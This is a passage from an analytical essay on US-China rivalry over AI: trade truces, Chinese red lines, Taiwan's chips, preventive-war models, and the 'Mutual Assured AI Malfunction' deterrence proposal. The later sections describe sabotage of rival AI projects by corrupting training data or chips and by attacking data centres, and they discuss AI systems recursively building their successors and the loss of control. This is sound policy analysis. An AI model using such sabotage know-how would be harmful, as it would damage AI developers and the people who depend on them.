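The United States needs time as well. A quick end to the truce would have brought back China's mineral controls while American manufacturers still had few other suppliers. Hsiao expects both governments to use the pause to prepare for the next round, with Washington looking for other sources of processed rare earths and Beijing trying to end its dependence on American technology. China may not finish first, because printing the most advanced chips without ASML's machines is harder than refining rare earths. Refining is a known process that other countries largely abandoned because it was dirty and unprofitable, so money and permits might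 solve much of the problem.

The truce would weaken if either side became less dependent on the other. Suppose the United States found enough rare earths elsewhere to make a breakdown less painful, raising its payoff when both sides cheat from 1 to 2. To keep the deal, it would then have to give the next round a weight of at least two thirds, up from 0.5. If it discounted the future as before, the truce would need at least a 74 percent chance of surviving each round, up from 56 percent.

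## Core interests and red lines

The United States and China can bargain over soybean orders and tariff rates because either government can give some up without much loss. According to the warning about conflict, measures in the AI rivalry have also begun to affect interests that governments say they will not trade. If so, a dispute over chips could provoke a response far larger than the chips themselves would justify.

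### From Dai Bingguo to the four red lines

The phrase "core interests" is fairly new in Chinese diplomacy. Swaine, in *China's Assertive Behavior*, traces it through official archives to a 1980 article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, about the interests of the West. In January 2003, Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan told US Secretary of State Colin Powell that Taiwan was among China's own core interests. Officials in Beijing feared that Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, would seek formal independence with American backing, which Swaine thinks is probably why they took up the phrase. One People's Daily article mentioned China's core interests in foreign policy in 2001, and 325 did in 2010.

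Dai Bingguo, the state councillor responsible for foreign policy, gave the standard definition at talks with American officials in July 2009. He named three elements:

- China's basic state system and national security
- its sovereignty and territorial integrity
- the continued stable development of its economy and society

In a joint statement in November 2009, Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao called respect for each other's core interests "extremely important". Chinese officials then cited the statement when objecting to US arms sales to Taiwan and presidential meetings with the Dalai Lama. The next joint statement, in January 2011, left out the phrase "core interests".

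Later that year, Beijing defined its core interests in a white paper on "peaceful development", which China Daily contrasted with a vaguer 2005 version. Chinascope's *State Council* summarises a Chinese editorial that hailed the paper as the first unequivocal statement that the political system was a core interest. But Dai had already put the state system first on his list.

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Xi told outgoing President Joe Biden that the United States must not challenge or cross four red lines, according to Xinhua's *Xi says U.S. must not cross four red lines* (2024). They were Taiwan, democracy and human rights, "China's path and system", and "China's development right". *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dates the list to the two men's meeting in Bali in 2022. The Lowy Institute, an Australian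 think tank, treats it as a newer formulation that Foreign Minister Wang Yi had tried out on his American counterpart.

The four red lines largely overlap with Dai's definition. They also share the weakness of naming subjects rather than actions. An American official cannot tell from "the Taiwan question" whether Beijing would respond to a visit, a missile sale or only a formal recognition of independence.

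The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking China's "Four Red Lines" and Its Warning to Trump* suggests that the party uses "human rights" to mean mainly economic development, for which it can claim credit. In its reading, the line about China's system warns Americans not to seek regime change or to distinguish the Chinese people from the party. The right to development probably concerns export controls and tariffs. The article also argues that Chinese leaders expected Trump to cross all four lines, and wanted a written record so that they could blame Washington for the consequences. The Washington Times column *Xi Jinping's Four Red Lines Ring False* (2024) dismisses the list as hypocrisy. The list would not be harmless even if it were hypocritical, because a government can be sincere about protecting its hold on power.

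### What Washington treats as non-negotiable

The United States has no comparable list of red lines. The closest equivalent is the set of "core, vital interests" in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025). One of them, as the technology news site MeriTalk reports, is that American technology and standards, especially in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should "drive the world forward". The strategy also treats secure supply chains and open sea lanes as vital. In a later document, the White House (2026) warns that potential adversaries want to disrupt economies by controlling critical minerals and are trying to steal American technology.

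Taken literally, the American interest in leading conflicts with China's right to development, because both countries can develop but only one can lead. In Lima, Xi objected to one country depriving another of development "so as to maintain its leading status", as translated in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*. That fairly describes the purpose Jake Sullivan gave for the 2022 chip controls.

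The United States appears to treat leadership in AI as a very important goal but not yet a red line. Washington has never said which Chinese advance it would refuse to tolerate, or how it would respond to one. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models in July, officials threatened sanctions. But the same administration had already agreed to the sale of H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, which suggests that it was willing to bargain over the American lead.

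*Divergence without divorce* (Chen and Chen, 2025) proposes that both countries set clear red lines for AI, and suggests military AI and classified data as red lines for the United States. These narrow lines would be more credible than a general claim to AI leadership, because few people doubt that a government would respond to an intrusion into its weapons systems.

### How a threat becomes believable

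A red line deters only if the other side expects a response. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that this expectation is hard to create because carrying out a threat usually hurts the government that made it, and by then the threat has already failed to deter. He argued that a government can make a threat more believable by giving up some of its freedom to back down. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet army, but an attack that killed American soldiers would have made it hard for any president to stay out of the war.

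In "Signaling Foreign Policy Interests" (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways leaders can make their commitment to an interest credible. A leader who ties hands makes a public promise that requires no spending now but would be humiliating to break. A leader who sinks costs spends money in advance, for instance by moving troops or building a base, which a government that did not care would be unlikely to do. Xi's statements on Taiwan tie his hands, and China's military build-up sinks costs. Fearon's model implies that leaders do better on average by tying hands, but that this also makes war more likely, because once both leaders have done it, neither may be able to retreat.

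A rival can also get around a red line in small steps, which Schelling called salami tactics. Suppose a government values something at 10 and would suffer losses of 3 in any fight to defend it. It would resist an attempt to seize the whole thing. But if the rival takes ten slices worth 1 each, fighting over any one slice would do the government more harm than losing it, so the government may let each go until it has lost everything.

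Now suppose the leader has publicly promised to respond and would lose 2.5 in standing by breaking that promise. Letting a slice go would then mean a total loss of 3.5, more than the loss of 3 from fighting. The promise gives the leader a reason to fight for any of the ten slices, which protects them all but can also start a war over one.

This may not apply to a government that does not face competitive elections. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested whether it does in survey experiments in China, published in 2019. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if their government had first made an explicit threat of force. But they approved of tough, vague talk even when nothing followed. An explicit threat therefore makes it harder for Beijing to back down than a phrase like "must not be challenged" does, which leaders can use at home with little risk of public disapproval.

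Vagueness has advantages in diplomacy. In January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defence perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded that June. Historians disagree about how much the speech mattered, but a country that says exactly what it will defend can suggest that it won't defend anything else. For decades American presidents have avoided saying plainly whether they would fight for Taiwan, hoping to deter Beijing from attacking and Taipei from declaring independence. Biden said four times that the United States would defend the island, and his officials tried to retract those statements.

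However, a rival may cross a vague line without knowing it, as American-led forces did in Korea later in 1950. If the line lies somewhere among ten possible steps, a cautious rival will stop early, but a bold one may cross it while expecting several more safe steps.

The China Focus commentary *President Trump 2.0 has not been an Orthodox China Hawk* argues that the US and Chinese governments know each other's intentions and red lines too well to believe each other's promises, and so doubts that misunderstanding is the problem. This is plausible for Taiwan, which they have discussed for more than fifty years, but less so for AI, where neither has said which measure it would find intolerable.

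Leaders also fear that retreating from one red line will weaken all the others. Obama said in 2012 that Syria's use of chemical weapons would be a red line. A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and instead of ordering strikes he accepted a deal under which Syria gave up its declared stockpile. Critics said this taught every adversary to ignore American threats. But Daryl Press had argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that governments in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests, and pay little attention to whether it kept its word before. If Press is right, leaders overestimate how much backing down hurts their credibility abroad, but the fear of losing it may still lead them to fight.

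### Whether "core interest" stretches to suit the occasion

Critics accuse Beijing of calling whatever it wants a core interest. The usual example is the South China Sea. In 2010, The New York Times reported that Chinese officials had called it a core interest in a private meeting with two senior Americans. Swaine found no public official source that did so, and knowledgeable American officials said the Chinese had not used the term in that meeting. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, maintained that Dai had used it with her two months after the meeting. At Lima in 2024, Xi defended China's claims in the South China Sea but did not include it in the list of red lines.

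Swaine found that up to 2011 the Chinese government had clearly applied the "core interest" label to only three places, Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, which is a narrower list than critics suggest. The general categories are much broader. "Stable development" could cover almost any tariff. In its account of the Lima meeting, the Foreign Ministry invoked core interests when discussing possible turmoil on the Korean Peninsula. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Defense White Paper* describes how official media, in explaining the armed forces' mission, added "developmental interests" to the older interests in security and sovereignty.

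Washington uses "national security" in a similar way, and invoked it in 2018 to put tariffs on Canadian steel. Xi said in Lima that the United States should not "overstretch the national security concept".

The sacrifices a government will make to protect an interest are better evidence of how much the interest matters than the label officials give it. *Hardening the Hard, Softening the Soft*, a study of China's regional diplomacy, argues that Beijing has become tougher on core interests and more flexible on significant but secondary ones. If so, an interest on which Beijing readily compromises is probably secondary, whatever officials call it.

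### Chips, chatbots and magnets

Chinese leaders say that American chip controls violate their country's right to development. Wang Yi told Secretary of State Antony Blinken in April 2024 that this right was "inalienable", and Xi told Biden that it was "not to be deprived of or ignored". But Beijing first responded to the 2022 controls with a complaint to the World Trade Organization. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron, and required licences to export gallium and germanium. In December 2024 it banned exports of those metals to the United States, one day after Washington tightened the controls again. The measures grew harsher but stayed economic, and Beijing later suspended several of them in return for concessions.

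When Washington offered better chips in 2026, Chinese officials hesitated to let companies buy them. A government that thought its survival depended on American processors would probably have taken as many as it could get. Chip controls do infringe the right to development as Xi defines it, but so far Beijing has treated that right as negotiable. This could change if AI became the main source of China's growth. Chip controls now slow one industry, but they would then threaten the "continued stable development" in Dai's definition.

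Foreign AI models could touch China's red line on its political system, because a chatbot can answer questions that censors would block. Beijing has mostly dealt with this through domestic law. Its 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and providers whose services can influence public opinion must register with the authorities. Anthropic and OpenAI do not officially serve China. Because Beijing can keep foreign models out, it has little reason to start an international crisis over them.

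The danger would be greater if the American government deliberately used AI against the Communist Party's rule, for example by running covert persuasion campaigns or helping Chinese citizens evade censorship on a large scale. Bessent's talk of spreading "U.S. values" through AI rules is much milder, but a suspicious Chinese official could see it as a first step toward such efforts. The American government has a similar worry, and its testers have measured how often DeepSeek's models repeat the party's claims.

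A cut in rare-earth supply works by much the same methods as the chip controls, but its damage comes sooner and is easier to reverse. Chip controls limit what China can build over several years. A shortage of rare-earth magnets can stop a factory within weeks, and one shut Ford's Chicago plant for a week in May 2025. A shortage could also delay missiles and fighter aircraft, which makes it harder for Washington to treat the cut as ordinary trade pressure. Beijing can undo the damage by issuing licences, whereas lifting the chip controls would not give Chinese chip designers back the years they had lost.

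Strong language has been a poor guide to what either side would do about rare earths. In May 2019, People's Daily told the Americans not to say that China had failed to warn them, wording it had used before China's border wars with India and Vietnam, but China did not cut off rare earth supplies that year. In October 2025, China announced sweeping controls and Trump threatened tariffs in reply, but both gave way to the Busan deal within three weeks.

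### Taiwan and the silicon shield

Taiwan is different because Beijing has repeatedly said it might use force. Its 2005 Anti-Secession Law provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are exhausted. In May 2026, Xi warned Trump that the two countries could "come into conflict" if they handled the issue badly, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

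The island also makes most of the chips on which frontier AI depends. A 2024 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association put Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic capacity at 69 percent in 2022, with the rest in South Korea, and projected that it would fall to 47 percent by 2032 as factories open in the United States and elsewhere. The often-quoted figure of more than 90 percent comes from their 2021 study, which put the share at 92 percent in 2019. AI processors depend on Taiwan more than these percentages suggest, because TSMC makes nearly all the leading designs. The research firm TrendForce put the company's share of the world's contract chipmaking revenue at about 70 percent in 2025. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona, but in 2025 Nvidia still had to send processors made there to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins them to their memory.

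The journalist Craig Addison's book *Silicon Shield* (2001) popularised the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island. The argument is that China would hesitate to attack because it needs Taiwan's chips, and that the United States would defend the island because it needs them too.

American export controls have weakened one part of Taiwan's "silicon shield", China's dependence on Taiwanese chips. In November 2024, on Washington's orders, TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so a war would now do less harm to China's AI companies than to Nvidia's American customers. American officials also want the United States to depend less on Taiwan. In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs, and argued that it could hardly protect Taiwan if Taiwan made nearly all of them. Taipei rejected the proposal.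 Lutnick's plan would make the United States better able to fight a long war over Taiwan, but might also give it less reason to enter one.

A more basic objection is that Beijing's claim to Taiwan has nothing to do with chips. The Communist Party has wanted the island since 1949, decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. The 2025 US National Security Strategy also treats Taiwan's position between north-east and south-east Asia as more important than its semiconductors.

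AI could still affect the timing or method of an attack. Invading Taiwan to capture its chip factories would make little sense, because they need a constant supply of foreign parts, chemicals, software and engineers. Stopping their output would be easier. Finished chips mostly leave by air, but Taiwan imports about 96 percent of its energy, and a blockade of gas tankers could cut power to the factories within weeks. A blockade would leave the factories intact, so Beijing could offer to lift it in return for concessions. AI makes that threat more powerful by making chips more valuable.

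It is less clear that China would gain an advantage in AI. Suppose that the United States has 20 units of AI computing power and adds 10 a year, 9 of them from Taiwan. China has 4 units and adds 2 a year, 0.5 of them from Taiwan. If Taiwan's production stopped, China would add 1.5 units a year and the United States only 1, but the United States would keep the chips it already had. If both countries' existing chips wore out evenly over five years, the American stock after *t* years would be 20 − 3*t* and the Chinese stock 4 + 0.7*t*. China's stock would equal the American one after about 4.3 years.

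These figures are invented, and a real war would also disrupt Chinese chipmaking, but they suggest that a blockade would be a slow way to overtake the United States. TSMC's first Arizona factory took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction to volume production, so American companies could replace part of the supply before China caught up. The case for acting early looks stronger to a government that expects its rival's lead to become permanent.

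The wider economic damage should also discourage Beijing. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut China's output by about 17 percent in the first year and America's by about 7 percent, and that a blockade would cut them by about 9 and 3 percent. Chinese factories need Taiwan's ordinary chips for phones, cars and appliances, even if they cannot buy its best AI processors. AI has probably made a blockade more useful as a threat, but carrying one out would still be expensive for China.

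### Arms sales and the Shenzhen statements

American arms sales are the most frequent cause of disputes over Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 directs Washington to provide what the island needs for self-defence. In 1982, President Ronald Reagan assured Taipei that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing about such sales. Chinese officials regard every sale as a violation of China's sovereignty, but their responses vary. In December 2025, after Washington announced packages worth about $11 billion, China sanctioned 20 American defence companies and held large military exercises around the island, but the trade truce between the two countries survived.

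Another arms package for Taiwan, worth about $14 billion, has been on hold for most of 2026. Congress informally cleared it in January, according to German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*, but the White House has not sent the formal notification needed for the sale to proceed. *Taiwan says it has not been told by US* (Blanchard and Lee, 2026) reports that Trump was still undecided after the Beijing summit in May. In August, hawks in Washington wanted him to approve the package before Xi's visit, while observers in The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026) warned that he would be miscalculating if he used it to pressure Beijing. After the visit, analysts in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought he might wait again because he and Xi had two more meetings planned that year.

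The administration says it has delayed arms sales to Taiwan because American forces need munitions for the war with Iran. That need is real, but Trump has also called the sales a "very good negotiating chip" and said that he discussed them with Xi "in great detail". ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reports that Taiwan's defence minister insisted in September that American policy on the sales had not changed.

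The two governments have also been bargaining over how Washington words its position on Taiwanese independence. Washington has traditionally said that it "does not support" independence. Beijing wants it to say that it "opposes" independence, which would put the United States on record against a choice that Taiwan's voters might make peacefully. At the White House in September, Xi urged Trump to "maintain the correct position of opposing" it, as if Trump had already adopted the wording. Trump did not take it up. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the summit covered Taiwan, but the American fact sheet did not mention it, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

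In Shenzhen on November 19, Xi said little about Taiwan. According to Xinhua, he said that the United States should "do the right thing" and avoid major disruptions to relations, and Trump said that the United States "does not support" Taiwanese independence, the traditional wording. The Chinese account did not mention arms sales, as AsiaOne's *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) notes, although Beijing has repeatedly demanded an end to them. In the translation that ABC News used, Xi said that Washington must "keep doing the right thing". If that is closer to what he meant, he was partly expressing approval, perhaps because the weapons had not gone to Taiwan.

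Taipei played down the meeting, saying hours before Xinhua's report that Taiwan was not the focus of the talks, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). In a rare concession, Beijing let a senior Taiwanese security official, Vincent Chao, come to Shenzhen with the island's delegation. The November language was milder than Xi's warning in May. It shows that Beijing was fairly content with the arrangement at the time, but gives little indication of how Beijing would respond if the arrangement ended.

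### When a core interest becomes part of a deal

Beijing's refusal to bargain over Taiwan means only that China will not give up any of its claim in exchange for something else. Chinese officials can still offer soybean purchases or mineral licences in the hope that Washington will sell Taiwan fewer weapons. Trump has opened American policy towards Taiwan to negotiation, and China can accept concessions on that policy without conceding anything about its own core interest.

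Such concessions change what each side regards as normal. The German Marshall Fund argues that Beijing sees the delay as proof that it has a say in the timing of arms sales, and that the longer the delay lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when it ends. A sale in February would have continued an old practice, but the same sale now could look like a broken promise, even though Trump has made no promise in public. Approving it around January 10, the next deadline in the trade truce, could also turn a dispute over soybeans and magnets into one over sovereignty.

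Offering money for something people consider sacred can also backfire. In a 2007 study by Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues, Israeli settlers and Palestinians considered hypothetical peace deals that required them to give up land or the right of return. Among those who regarded these as sacred, adding a material payment increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced both. The participants were members of the public, not officials, so the result may not carry over to Xi and his advisers. But it suggests that offering American chips in return for Chinese restraint over Taiwan could insult China's leaders, and that they may value a change of verb more than its practical effect would justify.

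Postponing weapons sales to Taiwan does not necessarily lead to war. The German Marshall Fund counts three earlier interruptions since 2005, one of which lasted from 2011 to 2015, and Beijing did not attack during any of them. A pause may even calm a tense period. It mainly harms Taiwan, which gets its defences later, and allies who wonder whether Washington would bargain over them too.

The fund recommends that the administration start by notifying Congress of a small part of the package. This would restore the principle that Beijing has no veto while giving it less to object to. But Chinese leaders might see it as the first part of a $14 billion sale, and they have warned against such sales in public so often that they could find it hard to ignore even a small one.

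## Fear of a decisive lead and the case for striking first

A government may also go to war over power that its rival does not have yet. If Beijing expects the United States to become overwhelmingly stronger within two years, American concessions today are worth little, because Washington could take them back later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It differs from the security dilemma because it can lead to an attack even when both governments want peace and understand each other well.

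### Why a fair bargain can fail

War destroys lives and property, so there should be some bargain that leaves both sides better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why states fight anyway. Sometimes they misjudge each other, because each has reasons to hide its weaknesses and exaggerate its resolve. A bargain can also fail when one side will later have a reason to break its promises and no court or police force can make it keep them.

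Suppose two countries are in dispute over a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both, and the war costs the attacker 0.1. One country has a 70 percent chance of winning now, but its rival is growing stronger, and by next year that chance will be only 20 percent. Attacking now is worth

*2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3*

If the country waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole of this year's prize. Next year the rival will offer only what the weaker country could expect from a war at that point, which is 0.2 − 0.1. Waiting is therefore worth at most

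*1 + (0.2 − 0.1) = 1.1*

So the country attacks, although its rival has offered all it can today. The rival could also promise 0.35 of next year's prize on top of all of this year's, leaving 1.35 for the declining country and 0.65 for itself. If the rival would also lose 0.1 from the war, it could expect only 0.5 from fighting, so both countries would do better with this bargain than with war. But both know that next year the rival will be strong enough to hand over only 0.1 instead of 0.35.

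If the later chance of winning is 50 percent, waiting is worth 1 + 0.4, or 1.4, and peace holds. More generally, an attack pays when the expected fall in the chance of winning is larger than the chance of losing today:

*chance now − chance later > 1 − chance now*

This condition leaves out the cost of war because a costly war also reduces what the weaker country can demand next year. The cost can be left out only while it is small. If the weaker country has a 20 percent chance of winning later, a war cost above 0.2 leaves it nothing to demand, and above 0.4 attacking is no longer worthwhile. Nuclear weapons raise the cost far beyond that, which is the main reason to doubt that the United States or China would start a preventive war. Untraceable sabotage might have a much lower cost.

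Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. One kind arises from a dispute over something that gives its holder future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips are similar, since a country that gives them up weakens its position in the next negotiation. Powell also points out that better information may not prevent war, since Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted.

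An advantage in striking first creates a related problem, which Fearon illustrates with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 1, each has a 55 percent chance of winning it if it attacks first, and war would do each of them damage worth 0.1. Each will refrain from attacking if it gets at least 0.45 of the prize, so they can agree on a division. If new weapons raise the first attacker's chance to 70 percent, each needs at least 0.6, and no division can give both that much. Cyber weapons may have this effect, because many depend on software flaws that the target could repair at any time.

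### What a decisive lead could consist of

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's AI chief), describes two levels of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked their power and water systems. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also make those deterrents useless, perhaps by using AI to find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or to run a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

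*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers, as the fastest route to a decisive lead. Even if ten thousand copies of an AI working at 100 times human speed accelerated research only tenfold, they would do ten years of research in one. The result might be superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

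Fearon, whose theory predicts war when power shifts quickly, doubts that AI could shift it far enough between nuclear powers. His chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that an attacker would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop any that survived. Either would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, so even a very intelligent machine could not reliably estimate the odds. The target could also add decoys, move its launchers or hide warheads elsewhere. Despite North Korea's tiny economy, its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by far stronger countries.

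A nuclear arsenal therefore limits how weak a country can become, though it protects the country's cities and government better than its distant interests. Fearon accepts that AI could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that even a modest increase in a first strike's chance of success could add to both sides' fears during a crisis. He also objects to arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect against every imaginable threat. Hendrycks's side could reply that leaders may not want to rely on such limits for their country's safety.

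### Why beliefs count for more than facts

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the Perry World House volume, argues that leaders' expectations about advanced AI matter more for deterrence than how fast it arrives. The earlier example supports this, because the worried country's decision depends on what it expects the rival's AI to do, whether or not that AI would really have worked. Suppose the country thinks its chance of winning might fall from 70 percent to 20 or might stay at 70. Attacking is still worth 1.3. Waiting is worth at most 1.6 − 0.5*b*, where *b* is the probability it gives to the fall, so it attacks when *b* is above 60 percent. If its rival would concede only 0.8 of this year's prize, the threshold drops to 20 percent.

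Rendall and colleagues think that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war, though they may also ignore the danger of losing control of AI. Such disbelief may be especially common in China. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that influential people there seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

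In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this a trap for people who want governments to take AI seriously, because informing leaders about powerful AI may make war more likely, but not informing them seems crazy. Clark was discussing *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). The paper examines three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

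The country that is ahead may have more reason to attack because it has a better chance of winning, even though the country that is behind has more to fear. Suppose a country with a monopoly has a 90 percent chance of winning now and expects 50 percent once its rival catches up. It attacks because that 40-point drop is larger than its 10 percent chance of losing today. A country that expects to fall from 50 percent to 20 percent does not attack, because the 30-point drop is smaller than its 50 percent chance of losing today. If this is right, the warning applies to Washington at least as much as to Beijing.

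Forecasts published in late 2026 have given both governments more reason to worry. In its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. Before the update, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The update also puts the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* reports that another group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

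Writing in 2025, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought armies and economies would need several more years to absorb it. A government with that much time can negotiate, build up its own industry or wait for its rival to stumble. An official who believes the new forecasts may think only a year or two remains for all of this. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate of how much AI has accelerated research at one lab, so outsiders could reasonably doubt the dates. Still, officials who plan for the worst could act on the forecasts without being convinced by them.

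The cryptography findings are a more concrete reason for fear. Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government about weaknesses their models had found in encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* says the National Security Agency asked that any further work be done by a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, from December 5, announced no pause. It said they had restricted access to the findings, which in their view pose no immediate threat to the public.

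Restricting access is sensible if criminals might exploit the weaknesses. But a Chinese official can see that an American spy agency may know how to break some of the codes China still uses, and can't tell which ones. The companies' reassurance doesn't address this worry, because a weakness that is harmless to the public can still be valuable to an intelligence service.

The danger to nuclear forces seems smaller. Fearon suggests protecting their communications with printed tables of random codes, which, if used properly, don't rely on mathematics that an AI could crack. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that nobody can assume discoveries that break encryption will stay inside one country. That should make an American advantage look temporary, but it also gives Washington a reason to use it quickly.

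### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that fear of a decisive lead could keep the peace. Under their proposal, a government that tried to use AI to dominate others would expect them to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It would address the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power, so the weaker country would not have to rely on promises about how the stronger one would later behave.

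The sabotage would begin with spying. Hackers or insiders might then corrupt a model's training data or make its chips fail more often. If that was not enough, a government could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the great powers are already in this standoff, whether or not they realise it. To make it safer, they want governments to spell out the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and without fortifications, and let rivals inspect suspicious projects. They see it as a temporary arrangement until governments can verify an agreement.

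Carrying out the threat would be AI conflict, so the proposal accepts a risk of limited conflict in the hope of avoiding something worse. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on four premises, and critics have challenged all four.

A government must first see what its rival is doing. Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House volume, expects governments to estimate each other's computing power fairly well, because large data centres are hard to hide. But such estimates may not show who controls a data centre abroad or how good the algorithms are. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers might spread training across many sites. Recursive self-improvement could also start inside an existing data centre, with nothing new for satellites to photograph.

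Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that security at most AI labs is so lax that a capable state can find out what it wants to know. IAPS also expects China to be able to follow technical progress inside American projects. This answer is reasonable for now, but it depends on a weakness that Washington wants to fix. If American companies protected their models from theft, Beijing would also see much less of what they were doing, and might take the new secrecy as a sign of something worse.

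The second premise is that sabotage would work. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Wildeford and Delaney answer that the owner could rebuild a damaged centre or move the training elsewhere.

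The best precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and was discovered in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, or roughly a tenth of the plant's total. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that American officials estimated it had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, although some experts thought the delay was shorter.

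Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months, and by 2013 it had about twice as many as before the attack. It didn't go to war over Stuxnet, though Iranian hackers later disrupted the websites of American banks. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. Stuxnet thus delayed the programme for a while and provoked limited retaliation, but it didn't end the programme or remove the pressure for an open attack.

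The sabotage also did nothing to deter Iran beforehand, because it depended on secrecy. To deter a rival, a government has to convince it that sabotage would succeed, but if the government reveals how it would break in, the rival can fix the vulnerability. A country can show off missiles without making them useless, so a government that wanted a convincing threat might end up relying on them, even though they are the most dangerous option.

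Sabotaging an AI project would differ from sabotaging Iran's centrifuges at Natanz. The defender could restore a model from a backup, which isn't possible with a shattered centrifuge. But training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so a saboteur might go unnoticed for months. The most important difference is that the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

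### Triggers and retaliation

The trigger for sabotage also has to be clear. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at the point where a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation entirely by itself. Wildeford and Delaney object that because AI progresses gradually, a country could advance in steps too small to provoke a response. They also point out that people see training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous.

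Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise limit. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one has taken down the American power grid. But unlike a national blackout, the day a lab's last human researcher stopped making decisions would go unnoticed outside the lab, and AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most of these companies plan for a recursion, so carrying out those plans would cross the proposed red line.

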